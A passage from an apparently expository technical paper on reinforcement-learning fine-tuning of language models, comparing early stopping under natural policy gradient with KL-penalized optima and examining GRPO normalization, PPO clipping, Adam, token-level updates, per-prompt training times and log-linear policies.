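Mei and colleagues prove the general bandit result for an entropy bonus, which is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. They assume exact gradients, one logit per response, rewards between 0 and 1 and a step size of at most $1/\beta$. Under these assumptions, the penalized objective approaches its maximum exponentially fast, at a rate that depends on a positive lower bound on the response probabilities during training. Any other reference policy reduces to this case if we add $\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$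 to each reward. The new rewards may fall outside the range from 0 to 1, but we can rescale the problem, which changes only the constants.

*Global Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Softmax Policy Gradient Beyond Tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) extends exponential convergence to policies whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of fixed features, with a KL penalty to a fixed reference distribution. The theorem assumes infinitesimal steps, exact gradients and features rich enough to represent the value of every action. It also requires that, for any nontrivial weighting of the features, the set of highest-scoring actions has zero probability under the reference distribution. A finite set of responses cannot meet this condition, because at least one response always scores highest and has positive probability. The theorem therefore complements the bandit result but does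 not bring it closer to language models.

Other changes to the optimizer also do not move the resting points. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) proves this for models that learn from agreement among their own answers. In that setting, natural and ordinary gradient have the same resting points, with the same stability. Multiplying the gradient by any positive definite matrix that depends only on the parameters does not move those points, provided that the network can adjust all its logits independently. Such a matrix cannot turn a nonzero gradient into zero, and this reason also applies to fixed rewards with a KL penalty.

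GRPO's normalization is an exception, because it divides the reward advantages by their standard deviation $\sigma_r$ but doesn't divide the KL penalty. At the fixed point, the log-ratio is $r(y)/(\beta\sigma_r)$ plus a constant. The policy is still on the tilting path, but its effective KL coefficient is $\beta\sigma_r$. In the example with two correct responses, training with exact gradients and a nominal coefficient of 1.74 converges to a 70% success rate, where $\sigma_r=0.46$ and the effective coefficient is 0.80.

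### When the optimum is too far away

Even if ordinary policy gradient is guaranteed to converge eventually, it can take too many steps to be practical. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$ up to 1/64, *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a one-prompt bandit with rewards of at most 1 and a reference policy that gives the best responses a total probability of at least 1/6. On this bandit, ordinary gradient ascent with exact gradients and a step size of at most 1/5 needs a number of steps exponential in $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ before its expected reward stays within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum. This holds for any KL coefficient, including zero.

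During the first phase, expected reward rises while the probability of the best response becomes exponentially small, and the gradient towards that response almost vanishes. A KL penalty does not prevent this, because its coefficient must be of order $\varepsilon$ or smaller to allow a nearly optimal final policy, and a penalty that weak pulls back strongly only after most of the decline in probability has happened. On the tilting path, the same bandit with $\varepsilon=1/64$ needs a training time of at most $64\log 6\approx115$.

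This weakens the practical case for using a KL penalty instead of early stopping. If a developer uses a small penalty coefficient and stops long before convergence, the result still depends on the optimizer, as it does with early stopping alone.

Huang and colleagues propose resetting the reference often and using a strong penalty, so that in each round ordinary gradient ascent solves a small problem whose optimum is close to the current policy. They prove that if every round ends close enough to its optimum, expected reward improves at almost the rate guaranteed for the exact path, and for most prompts the best responses keep at least half their original probability throughout. For policies built on fixed features, the total number of steps grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^3$ instead of exponentially. With ordinary gradient ascent, resets can therefore keep the policy near the tilting path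 as well as move it further along.

### What PPO and Adam share with a natural step

PPO compares each response's probability with its probability under the policy that generated the batch. If this ratio is $w$, PPO maximizes the average of

$$\min\bigl(wA,\ \mathrm{clip}(w,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\bigr),$$

where $\epsilon$ is often 0.2. Once a response with a positive advantage has become 20% more likely, it contributes no further gradient. Like a natural step, this rule measures change in the policy and not in the parameters. But it limits only the size of the change. At the first gradient step on a fresh batch all ratios are 1, so the clipped and unclipped gradients are identical, and that step is an ordinary policy gradient step. In the language-model runs by Lochab and colleagues, there was one gradient update per batch, so clipping had no effect at all.

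With many updates per batch, clipping changes the direction. In the example with two correct responses, B reaches its limit first and C can catch up, which counteracts the collapse. But with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, B and C both start with positive advantages and have the same limit, although a natural step would raise C's logit more. Clipping therefore does not restore the tilting path in general.

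In the analysis by Huang and colleagues, a KL penalty to the current policy makes the natural step the target of each round, while clipping reduces the number of samples needed when some ratios become large. They choose clipping limits just wide enough to leave the target unclipped. The algorithm for Kimi K1.5 and Kimi K2 approximates the same target more directly by fitting the log-ratio between the new and current policies to the reward minus a baseline. When the baseline is the average reward, the fit is biased towards the current policy, and Huang and colleagues show that smaller steps reduce this bias.

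The Adam optimizer rescales each parameter's update separately, dividing a running average of the parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of its squared gradient. Suppose the parameters are the logits themselves and the gradients are exact. In the example with two correct responses, B's gradient starts at three times C's. Adam divides out this factor, so both logits rise by the same amount and the odds stay at 3 to 1. B's gradient therefore remains three times C's, and later steps also raise both logits equally. For right-or-wrong rewards, an idealized Adam thus follows the tilting path.

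Adam and natural policy gradient no longer agree when rewards take more than two values. If responses A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, Adam's first step lowers A's logit and raises B's and C's, all by the same amount, whereas a natural step raises C's logit more than B's. Adam keeps roughly the sign of each gradient and discards its size, which partly reflects how good the response is.

In a language model, each network weight affects the probabilities of many responses, so rescaling the gradient separately for each weight cannot remove the factor $\pi_y$ from each response's update. A natural gradient step removes it by using the whole Fisher matrix, whose off-diagonal entries describe how changes to different weights combine to affect the policy.

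## Does the result hold when a response is many tokens?

A language model that writes token by token still follows the tilting path under natural policy gradient if the steps are very small and each next-token probability can change independently. With larger steps, the model leaves the path even when the gradients are exact, because the value of an opening token depends on how the model will continue, and training changes those continuations.

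### The value of a prefix

Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, describe text generation as a Markov decision process, in which an agent makes a series of choices and each choice affects the next state. The state, which we call the prefix, is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far. The action is the next token, and the agent receives the reward only with the token that ends the response.

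Suppose the reference model's first token is L or R with equal probability. R ends the response and earns a reward of 1. After L, there are two equally likely endings, one that earns 0 and one that earns 2. The complete responses with rewards 0, 2 and 1 therefore have reference probabilities 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5.

Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the value of prefix $s$, the expected final reward if policy $\pi$ completes the response from there. Before training, L and R both have value 1, so neither is preferable. But training makes the better ending more likely after L, so L becomes the better first token. At $\beta=1$, the KL-regularized optimum gives L a probability of 0.607.

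Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive this optimum one token at a time. In the notation used here, with $sa$ for the prefix $s$ followed by token $a$, their result is

$$\pi^*(a|s)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{V^*(sa)/\beta},\qquad V^*(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{V^*(sa)/\beta}.$$

For a complete response, $V^*$ is the reward. For a prefix, it is a "soft" value, which gives extra weight to good continuations. At $\beta=1$, the soft value of L is $\log\frac{1+e^2}{2}\approx1.434$, which is between L's ordinary values under the reference policy (1) and the optimal policy (1.762). Natural policy gradient uses only ordinary values, so it isn't obvious that the method should reach the optimal policy.

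### The theorem for sequential decisions

Müller and Cayci prove the equivalence for Markov decision processes with a discount factor $\gamma<1$, which multiplies a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$. Let $R(\pi)$ be the expected discounted reward, multiplied by $1-\gamma$, and let $d^\pi(s)$ be the discounted share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$. They measure the distance between policies by

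$$D(\pi,\pi_0)=\sum_s d^\pi(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|s)\bigr).$$

The weights come from $\pi$, so a change of behaviour costs little in states that the new policy rarely visits. If training starts at $\pi_0$ and follows the natural gradient of $R$ with infinitesimal steps and no penalty, then at every time $t>0$

$$\pi_t=\arg\max_\pi\Bigl\{R(\pi)-\frac1t\,D(\pi,\pi_0)\Bigr\}.$$

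With a single state, $D$ is the ordinary KL divergence and this is the bandit result.

During training, the probabilities change according to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi_t(a|s)=A^{\pi_t}(s,a),$$

where the advantage $A^\pi(s,a)$ is the gain in expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and following $\pi$ afterwards, over following $\pi$ from the start. The frequency $d^\pi(s)$ does not appear. A rarely visited state has a small gradient, but its entries in the Fisher matrix are small by the same factor, and the two cancel. Ordinary policy gradient keeps the factor, so it changes the policy more slowly at prefixes that the model rarely reaches.

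The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, exact gradients, and an initial policy that gives every action some probability. It also assumes that every policy that does so visits every state, and that the probabilities in one state can change without affecting those in another. A neural network with shared parameters does not meet this last assumption.

As $t$ grows, the policy converges to $\pi^*$, the optimal policy with the smallest $D$ from $\pi_0$. Müller and Cayci prove that the reward shortfall is at most of order $t^c e^{-\Delta t}$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest loss from a single suboptimal action followed by optimal play, and $c=D(\pi^*,\pi_0)/(1-\gamma)$. A lower bound with the same exponential factor shows that no better exponent is possible.

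The two-token example has no discount, but its exact path shows the same behaviour. Choosing R loses 1 compared with the best response and choosing the bad ending loses 2, so $\Delta=1$. The shortfall falls from 0.0134 at time 5 to 0.0049 at time 6, a factor of about $e$. For right-or-wrong rewards, a token is suboptimal only if it makes a correct answer unreachable, which loses the whole reward of 1, so $\Delta=1$ however long the responses are.

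### Why a sequential problem becomes a linear program

The bandit proof relied on expected reward being linear in the probabilities, but it is not linear in next-token probabilities. If the model chooses L with probability $p$ and then the better ending with probability $q$, the expected reward is $1-p+2pq$, which contains the product $pq$.

The proof therefore describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. In the example these state-action frequencies are $p$ for L, $1-p$ for R, $pq$ for the better ending and $p(1-q)$ for the worse one. Expected reward is linear in these frequencies, since it equals the frequency of R plus twice the frequency of the better ending. The constraints on the frequencies are also linear (for example, the two endings together must occur as often as L), so maximizing reward is a linear program. Dividing each frequency $\nu(s,a)$ by the total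 frequency of state $s$ recovers the policy.

The penalty comes from the negative conditional entropy,

$$\phi(\nu)=\sum_{s,a}\nu(s,a)\log\frac{\nu(s,a)}{\sum_b\nu(s,b)},$$

which is larger when the state makes the action more predictable. Neu, Gómez and Jonsson, in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the Bregman divergence of $\phi$ is exactly the visit-weighted divergence $D$. It follows that $D$ is convex in the frequencies, although Müller and Cayci point out that it need not be convex in the policy.

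Müller and Montúfar (2022), in *Geometry and convergence of natural policy gradient methods*, show that the second derivatives of $\phi$ assign the same length to a small policy change as Kakade's Fisher matrix does. Steepest ascent therefore follows the same path under both. Each point on this path solves the penalized problem with coefficient $1/t$, by the central path property for linear programs.

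### From tokens to whole responses

Text allows a much shorter proof. Once the model has chosen a token, the next prefix is certain, and there is no discount. The advantage of a token is therefore the value of the new prefix minus the value of the old one. Adding the advantages along a response $y$, with prefixes $s_0,\dots,s_{n-1}$ and tokens $a_0,\dots,a_{n-1}$, cancels every intermediate value:

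$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}A^\pi(s_i,a_i)=r(y)-V^\pi(s_0)=r(y)-J(\pi).$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the average reward over responses to the prompt. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, derive this identity for deterministic environments in general. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so natural gradient with infinitesimal steps gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi_t(y)=r(y)-J(\pi_t).$$

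This is the same equation as for a bandit whose actions are whole responses. Starting from the reference policy, its solution is $\pi_t(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)}$.

In the example, the ordinary value of L rises from 1 to 1.762 between times 0 and 1. Its average over that period is 1.434, which is the soft value at the optimum. For every prefix, the average ordinary value from time 0 to time $t$ equals the soft value at $\beta=1/t$. Training over time therefore accounts for future improvements in the continuation without explicitly calculating soft values.

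The penalty also becomes the KL divergence between whole responses, because the chain rule for KL divergence makes the expected sum of the token divergences equal to the divergence of the complete sequences (*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, 2026). At time 1 in the example, the first token contributes 0.023. The model reaches the second token with probability 0.607, and that token then contributes 0.328, so the total is 0.023 + 0.607 × 0.328 = 0.222. A discount would give later tokens less weight, and the sum would no longer equal the divergence between whole responses.

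Lee and Ryu point out that most convergence proofs for policy gradient assume a discount, although language-model training usually has none. Without a discount, a tiny change in the policy can make the expected reward jump. For example, an agent that stays in one place forever might score 0, while an agent with any positive probability of leaving eventually leaves and scores −1. Lee and Ryu handle undiscounted problems by counting expected visits to the states that an agent eventually leaves for good. When responses have a length limit, text generation visits each prefix at most once, so the expected number of visits is the probability of reaching that prefix.

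The short proof needs an environment without randomness. An agent that searches the web may get different results for the same query, so its reward depends partly on what Pan and Schölkopf call luck. Suppose that after L, a coin flip in the environment, rather than the model, decides whether the reward is 0 or 2. The value of L is always 1, and natural gradient leaves L's probability at 0.5. The KL-regularized optimum is also 0.5, since choosing L more often would not raise expected reward. Early stopping and the KL penalty still agree, as they do in Müller and Cayci's theorem, which allows random transitions. Tilting the probabilities of whole episodes would again give L a probability of 0.607, but no policy can produce the tilted distribution because that would require changing the coin's odds.

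### The error from finite steps

In the bandit, a natural gradient step of any size stays on the tilting path. With several tokens, a step of size $\eta$ multiplies each next-token probability by $e^{\eta A(s,a)}$ and then divides by a normalizer,

$$Z(s)=\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,e^{\eta A(s,a)}.$$

Multiplying these updates along a response gives

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y)=\pi(y)\,\frac{e^{\eta(r(y)-J(\pi))}}{\prod_i Z(s_i)}.$$

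The bandit has one normalizer, which is the same for all responses. Here different responses pass through different prefixes, so their normalizers differ too. Since the average advantage at any prefix is zero,

$$\log Z(s)\approx\tfrac12\,\eta^2\,\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|s)}\bigl(A(s,a)\bigr).$$

At each step, each prefix therefore lowers the log-probability of the responses that pass through it by an amount of order $\eta^2$, which is largest where the choice of the next token matters most. A run to training time $T$ takes $T/\eta$ steps, so the total error is of order $\eta T$ and goes to zero as $\eta$ does.

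In the example, a single step of size 1 leaves the probability of L at 0.5, because L and R have equal values when the algorithm computes the gradient. The same step raises the probability of the better ending after L to 0.881, which is correct at $\beta=1$. This makes L more valuable, but the step doesn't adjust the probability of L to reflect its new value. With smaller steps, later updates can respond to the change in value.

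| Steps to time 1 | Step size | Probability of L | Shortfall in the log-odds of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.434 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.558 | 0.203 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.583 | 0.098 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.598 | 0.039 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.606 | 0.004 |
| Exact optimum | – | 0.607 | 0 |

The policy after one large step is not a KL-regularized optimum for any coefficient. Its log-ratios for the responses with rewards 0, 1 and 2 are −1.434, 0 and 0.566, but on the tilting path the log-ratio would increase by the same amount from reward 0 to 1 as from 1 to 2. Even at this step size, the policy's expected reward is only slightly lower, at 1.381 compared with 1.399 for the policy on the tilting path with the same KL divergence.

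Averaged over responses from the current policy, the error from one step does not grow with the length of the response, even though every token adds a normalizer. The advantages of successive tokens are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the final reward, and the error is about $\tfrac12\eta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(r)$. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more general version of this variance decomposition, with another term for randomness in the environment.

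Expected reward rises at a rate equal to the same variance, so these average errors add up to about $\eta/2$ times the reward gain. For a run that raises the success rate from 10% to 90% with $\eta=0.1$, the sum is about 0.04 in log-probability, while the tilt strength is 4.39. Individual responses can have larger errors, especially if they pass through many prefixes where the next token strongly affects success. But with exact natural gradients, response length alone is little reason to doubt that training time corresponds to a KL coefficient.

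Neu and colleagues show that multiplying by $e^{\eta A}$ and normalizing only approximates a mirror descent step with divergence $D$, because it keeps the old state frequencies. The exact step removes the error completely. It uses soft values, which an algorithm can compute by working backwards from the ends of responses. In the example, one exact step reaches 0.607. For a language model, computing the soft value of a prefix requires averaging $e^{\eta r}$ over all its possible continuations, so taking more, smaller steps is usually easier.

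### Token-level updates in practice

Practical algorithms often reuse a batch of responses for several updates, which creates an error similar to that of one large step. Han and Hu describe the objective behind PPO, in which the prefixes and advantages come from the policy that generated the batch and only the next-token probabilities change. In the example, L and R have equal advantages under the old policy, so the objective does not favor raising L's probability in further updates on the same batch, however much the ending after L improves. Training must sample new responses before L's higher value can affect the updates.

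*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the same approximation in terms of probability ratios. If an update multiplies the probability of token $i$ by $1+\delta_i$, it multiplies the probability of the response by the product of these factors. The token-level objective in effect replaces this product with $1+\sum_i\delta_i$. When each token of a 1,000-token response becomes 0.1% more likely, the true ratio is about 2.72, but the approximation gives 2. For the approximation to be accurate, the sum of the $\delta_i$ must be small, as well as each $\delta_i$. Using the full product avoids this error, but the product varies so much between responses that a few samples can dominate the gradient.

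In experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, Zheng and colleagues found that splitting a batch of responses into several successive updates caused instability, because the later updates used responses from an outdated policy. They needed both clipping and a method that holds fixed which parts of the model process each token to limit the instability. This is consistent with the analysis, but a run can be stable without staying close to the tilting path, and these runs used ordinary gradients rather than natural gradients.

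With ordinary gradients, even how a tokenizer divides the text affects the result. *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (2026) compares a policy that treats the words aa, ab, ba and bb as single tokens with one that writes them letter by letter. An update that rewards a sampled ab doesn't change the odds of aa against ba in the whole-word policy, but generally does in the letter-by-letter policy.

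This effect remains even with exact gradients. Suppose the four words aa, ab, ba and bb are equally likely, and only ab earns a reward of 1. With whole-word tokens, ordinary policy gradient initially leaves the odds of aa against ba, which are equally rewarded, at 1 to 1. With one token per letter, it raises the log of these odds at an initial rate of 0.125, because making ab more likely also makes a more likely as the first letter. Natural gradient with letter tokens keeps the odds the same, because its change to the first letter's probabilities raises the log-odds at rate 0.5 and its change to the second letter's probabilities lowers them at the same rate.

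## Many prompts, limited models and sampled gradients

With many prompts, exact natural policy gradient still gives every prompt the same effective KL coefficient. Common ways of scaling advantages and choosing prompts give each prompt its own coefficient instead. If the model cannot adjust every response separately, early stopping and a KL penalty can produce different policies even with exact gradients. Sampling adds noise, which natural policy gradient amplifies most for rare responses.

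### One training time for all prompts

Suppose that training draws prompt $x$ with probability $\rho(x)$ and that the model has a separate logit for every response to every prompt. The factor $\rho(x)$ cancels between the gradient and the Fisher matrix, as the frequency of a token prefix did. Agarwal and colleagues prove this cancellation for softmax policies in general, and *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the update therefore does not depend on the distribution of starting states, which here are the prompts. After $t$ steps,

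$$\pi_t(y|x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\eta t\,r(x,y)}\quad\text{for every prompt }x.$$

This policy maximizes average reward minus $1/(\eta t)$ times the average KL divergence, because that objective is a sum with a separate term for each prompt. Ordinary policy gradient, by contrast, moves more slowly on rare prompts.

### How GRPO gives each prompt its own clock

GRPO divides a prompt's advantages by the standard deviation of its rewards. If a natural gradient step used these advantages, the prompt's tilt strength would grow at a rate of one over that standard deviation. For right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the success rate. This is about 0.1 at a 1% success rate and 0.5 at 50%, so the tilt strength would grow about five times as fast for the harder prompt.

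The speeds change as the success rates change. Each success rate $p$ grows at the rate $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so $\arcsin\sqrt p$ grows at the constant rate ½. At training time 1, the prompt that started at 1% has reached 32%, with an effective KL coefficient of 0.26, and the prompt that started at 50% has reached 92%, with a coefficient of 0.41. By time 1.5 the order has reversed, with coefficients of 0.21 for the first prompt and 0.15 for the second, so no single $\beta$ describes this model at either time.

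These figures assume the exact standard deviation for each prompt, but in practice GRPO estimates it from a small group of responses. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) derive the exact update for a group of $G$ responses of which $k$ are correct. The update's size is proportional to the group's standard deviation, $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, so it is zero if the responses are all right or all wrong. Averaging this size over possible groups and dividing by $p(1-p)$ gives the prompt's speed relative to training without dividing by the standard deviation.

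| Success rate | Speed, very large groups | Speed, groups of 8 | Groups of 8 with no signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.0 | 2.6 | 92% |
| 5% | 4.6 | 2.5 | 66% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 2.1 | 17% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1% |

With groups of eight, training moves the 1% prompt only 1.4 times as fast as the 50% prompt. A prompt's speed cannot exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 2.6 for eight responses. Small groups therefore keep the prompts' speeds closer together, though most of the hard prompt's groups produce no gradient.

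DAPO, another training algorithm, discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, because they provide no signal. Bay and Yearick simulate a version that redraws a prompt's group until it contains both right and wrong answers. With natural steps and groups of eight, this rule would make the 1% prompt progress about 18 times as fast as the 50% prompt.

GRPO normally uses ordinary gradients, however, and dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards then makes prompts' training times more similar. For a prompt whose success probability $p$ depends on a single logit, the log-odds of success rise at the rate $p(1-p)$ under ordinary gradient, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ with the division and large groups, and 1 under natural gradient. The log-odds of a 1% prompt therefore rise about 25 times more slowly than those of a 50% prompt under ordinary gradient, five times more slowly with the division,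 and at the same rate under natural gradient. In a simulation of 6,000 such prompts, with groups of eight and 150 steps, Bay and Yearick found that the hardest quarter reached an average success rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it.

They also applied their formulas to 215,608 mathematics problems, using the success rates of Llama-3.1-8B. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would give no signal at a given step. The model solved 11.2% of the problems in either all or none of its 64 attempts, and no group size would provide a signal for problems that it always or never solves.

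The effect on accuracy varies. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. After 300 steps, dividing by each prompt's standard deviation had raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones. The division made no clear difference in a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) also reports little effect, over 80 steps in a 1-billion-parameter model. But accuracy is not a reliable measure of the clocks, since two models with the same average accuracy can have very different coefficients on individual prompts.

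### Uneven sampling of prompts

In the tabular model, a natural gradient step computed from a batch changes the policy only on the prompts in that batch. A prompt's training time is therefore the step size multiplied by the number of batches that contain it. If a developer includes hard prompts in three times as many batches, the effective KL coefficient for those prompts falls to a third.

Uneven sampling can also correct uneven speeds. IS-GRPO, a GRPO variant by Ge and colleagues, samples prompts in proportion to their reward standard deviation and divides the advantages by that standard deviation. The differences in sampling frequency offset the differences in speed, so with natural steps every prompt would have the same training time on average. In practice, IS-GRPO uses a running estimate of each standard deviation, so the correction is only approximate.

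A KL penalty is less sensitive than early stopping to the choice of prompts. If training measures the penalty on the same prompts as the reward, drawing a prompt more often strengthens both equally, so at convergence every prompt has the same coefficient $\beta$, however often it is drawn. This is an advantage when the mixture of prompts is uneven. GRPO loses it because it divides each prompt's reward advantages by the standard deviation of that prompt's rewards but doesn't divide the penalty.

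### When the model cannot follow the reward

A neural network cannot set every response's probability independently. The simplest model of this limitation gives each response $y$ a short list of numbers $\phi(y)$, called features, and allows only policies of the form

$$\pi_\theta(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi(y)}.$$

Such policies are called log-linear. Their Fisher matrix is the covariance matrix of the features, and the gradient of expected reward is the covariance of the features with the reward. The natural gradient is therefore

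$$w(\pi)=\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(\phi)^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(\phi,r),$$

the vector of slopes in a least-squares regression of reward on features, using responses drawn from the current policy. Yuan, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Log-Linear Policies*, use the corresponding regression for sequential decisions, with advantages in place of rewards.

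A run with very small steps that stops at time $T$ ends at

$$\theta_T=\int_0^T w(\pi_t)\,dt.$$

With a KL penalty, the gradient is zero when $\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(\phi,r)=\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(\phi)\,\theta$, so the penalized optimum satisfies

$$\theta=\frac{w(\pi_\theta)}{\beta}.$$

Early stopping adds up the regression slopes along the whole run, while the penalized optimum depends only on the slopes at the end. If the reward is a linear function of the features, the slopes are the same under every policy, and the two methods give the same result when $\beta=1/T$. Otherwise the slopes of the best linear fit change as the policy shifts probability to different responses, so the two methods can differ.

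In the three-response example, A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 2. If their only feature has values 0, 1 and 3, it exaggerates the difference between B and C. The slope is then 0.714 at the reference policy. As A becomes rare, it falls towards 0.5, the slope between B and C alone.

| $\theta$ | Slope $w$ | Training time to reach it | Matching $1/\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.714 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.653 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
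| 1 | 0.615 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| 2 | 0.564 | 3.23 | 3.55 |
| 3 | 0.531 | 5.06 | 5.65 |

With one feature, all the policies lie on a single line, and both methods pass through the same ones. Only the ratio of training time to $1/\beta$ changes, here by at most about 12%. A developer could correct for this by choosing a slightly different stopping time.

With two features, there may be no right stopping time. Suppose a response earns a reward of 1 only if it is polite and cites a source. The reference policy is polite with probability 0.5 and, independently, cites a source with probability 0.1. The model can change the odds of each feature but cannot make one depend on the other. The slope of reward on each feature is then the probability of the other.

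| Policy | Polite | Cites a source | Expected reward | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Stopped at time 4.45 | 0.794 | 0.630 | 0.50 | 1.014 |
| Penalized optimum, $\beta=0.335$ | 0.852 | 0.587 | 0.50 | 0.991 |

Early in training, few responses cite a source, so politeness adds little reward. The stopped run keeps the effect of those early steps and ends up producing polite responses less often than the penalized optimum. Its path keeps the ratio between the probabilities of lacking each trait at its initial value, and no penalized optimum with a positive, finite $\beta$ has that ratio here. The two policies have almost the same reward and KL divergence, so a plot of reward against KL divergence would barely distinguish them.

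In a real network the features change during training, because a weight's effect on a response's log-probability depends on the other weights. This is another reason the policy reached by stopping early can depend on its training history.

### What convergence theorems say about limited models

Yuan and colleagues prove that natural policy gradient with log-linear policies approaches the best achievable reward at a geometric rate if the step size also grows geometrically. The reward gap shrinks only to a floor, which depends on how badly the features fit the action values and how accurately the algorithm solves the regression. Apart from the error due to poor features, reaching a gap of $\varepsilon$ takes a number of samples proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$.

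Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, analyse RLHF with log-linear policies, a linear reward model and a KL penalty. They prove that a variant of natural policy gradient has an optimization error of order $e^{-t}/\beta$ after $t$ steps. Their main results assume that the policy class contains the KL-regularized optimum for the true reward. If the class also contains the reference policy, the true reward must be linear in the policy's features, up to a constant for each prompt, which is the case where stopping early and penalizing KL agree. When the true reward isn't linear in the reward model's features, their bound for RLHF has an extra error term that more data does not remove.

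Both papers bound the gap between a policy's reward and the best possible reward. A run can satisfy such a bound without passing near any of the penalized optima, as the example with politeness and sources suggests.

### How changes spread to other prompts

Shared parameters also change the model's behaviour on prompts that were never in training. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, study this with a model that first chooses a strategy $z$, such as algebra or exhaustive search, and then writes an answer. The probability of each strategy depends on fixed features of the prompt. If the features of the training prompts $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are orthogonal, the strategy probabilities on a new prompt $x'$ satisfy

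$$\pi_t(z|x')\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z|x')\prod_{i=1}^n\left[\frac{\pi_t(z|x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z|x_i)}\right]^{c_i},$$

where $c_i$ measures the overlap between the features of $x'$ and $x_i$. In other words, the log-ratio on the new prompt is a weighted sum of the log-ratios on the training prompts.

For example, suppose training multiplies the odds of algebra against search by $e^2$ on one training prompt, and the overlap with a new prompt is 0.5. The odds on the new prompt then rise by a factor of $e$. If the model originally chose the two strategies equally often on the new prompt, where only search works, its chance of choosing search falls from 50% to 27%. With ten such training prompts, the overlaps add up and the odds rise by a factor of $e^{10}$. So neither a KL penalty on the training prompts nor a short run on them guarantees a small change elsewhere.

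In this model, two policies that choose strategies with the same probabilities on all training prompts also do so on every new prompt. So if early stopping and a KL penalty give the same probabilities on the training prompts, they also give the same probabilities on new ones. But Cheng and colleagues analyze ordinary gradients, and with these the two methods need not agree even on the training prompts. They let training converge with a KL penalty and then let $\beta$ approach zero. The resulting policy keeps the reference odds among the strategies with the most total support from training. They note that without the penalty, ordinary policy gradient collapses, as it does in the bandit.

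They compared these predictions with GRPO runs on 48,000 mathematics problems. Both Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model's score rose while the other's fell. Qwen rarely succeeded at a planning task called BoxNet before training. Its single-attempt success there rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. But on several mathematics benchmarks, single-attempt accuracy rose while the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell.

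The researchers also used a language model to classify the strategies in Qwen's solutions to 240 questions. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that was absent from 16 samples of the original model, but these strategies may not be new, because a strategy with a probability of 5% has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 samples. These results fit the idea that training reweights existing strategies. Benchmark scores don't test the formula itself, though, because that would require measuring the overlaps.

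### Responses that training never samples

An exact natural step adds $\eta\,r(y)$ to the logit of every response. With one sampled response $a$, the usual unbiased estimate adds

$$\frac{\eta\,r(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

to the logit of $a$ and nothing to the others. The division by $\pi(a)$ makes up for how seldom a rare response appears. In the three-response example with $\eta=0.1$, an exact first step raises the probability of C from 0.10 to 0.116. A sampled step that happens to draw C raises it to 0.45, and a step that draws B lowers it to 0.09.

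If a response never appears in a sample, its probability changes only because the probabilities must sum to 1 or because it shares parameters with other responses. Suppose a response has a probability of one in a million and a reward 1 higher than all the others. On the exact path, it becomes as likely as all the others combined at a tilt strength of 13.8. But if a run starts by drawing 100,000 samples, there is a 90% chance that none of them is this response.

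For a fixed training time, more samples bring the run back towards the path. With $B$ responses per step and the current expected reward $J$ subtracted from each reward, the noise in a response's logit after time $T$ has a variance of roughly

$$\frac{\eta T}{B}\,(r-J)^2\left(\frac1\pi-1\right)$$

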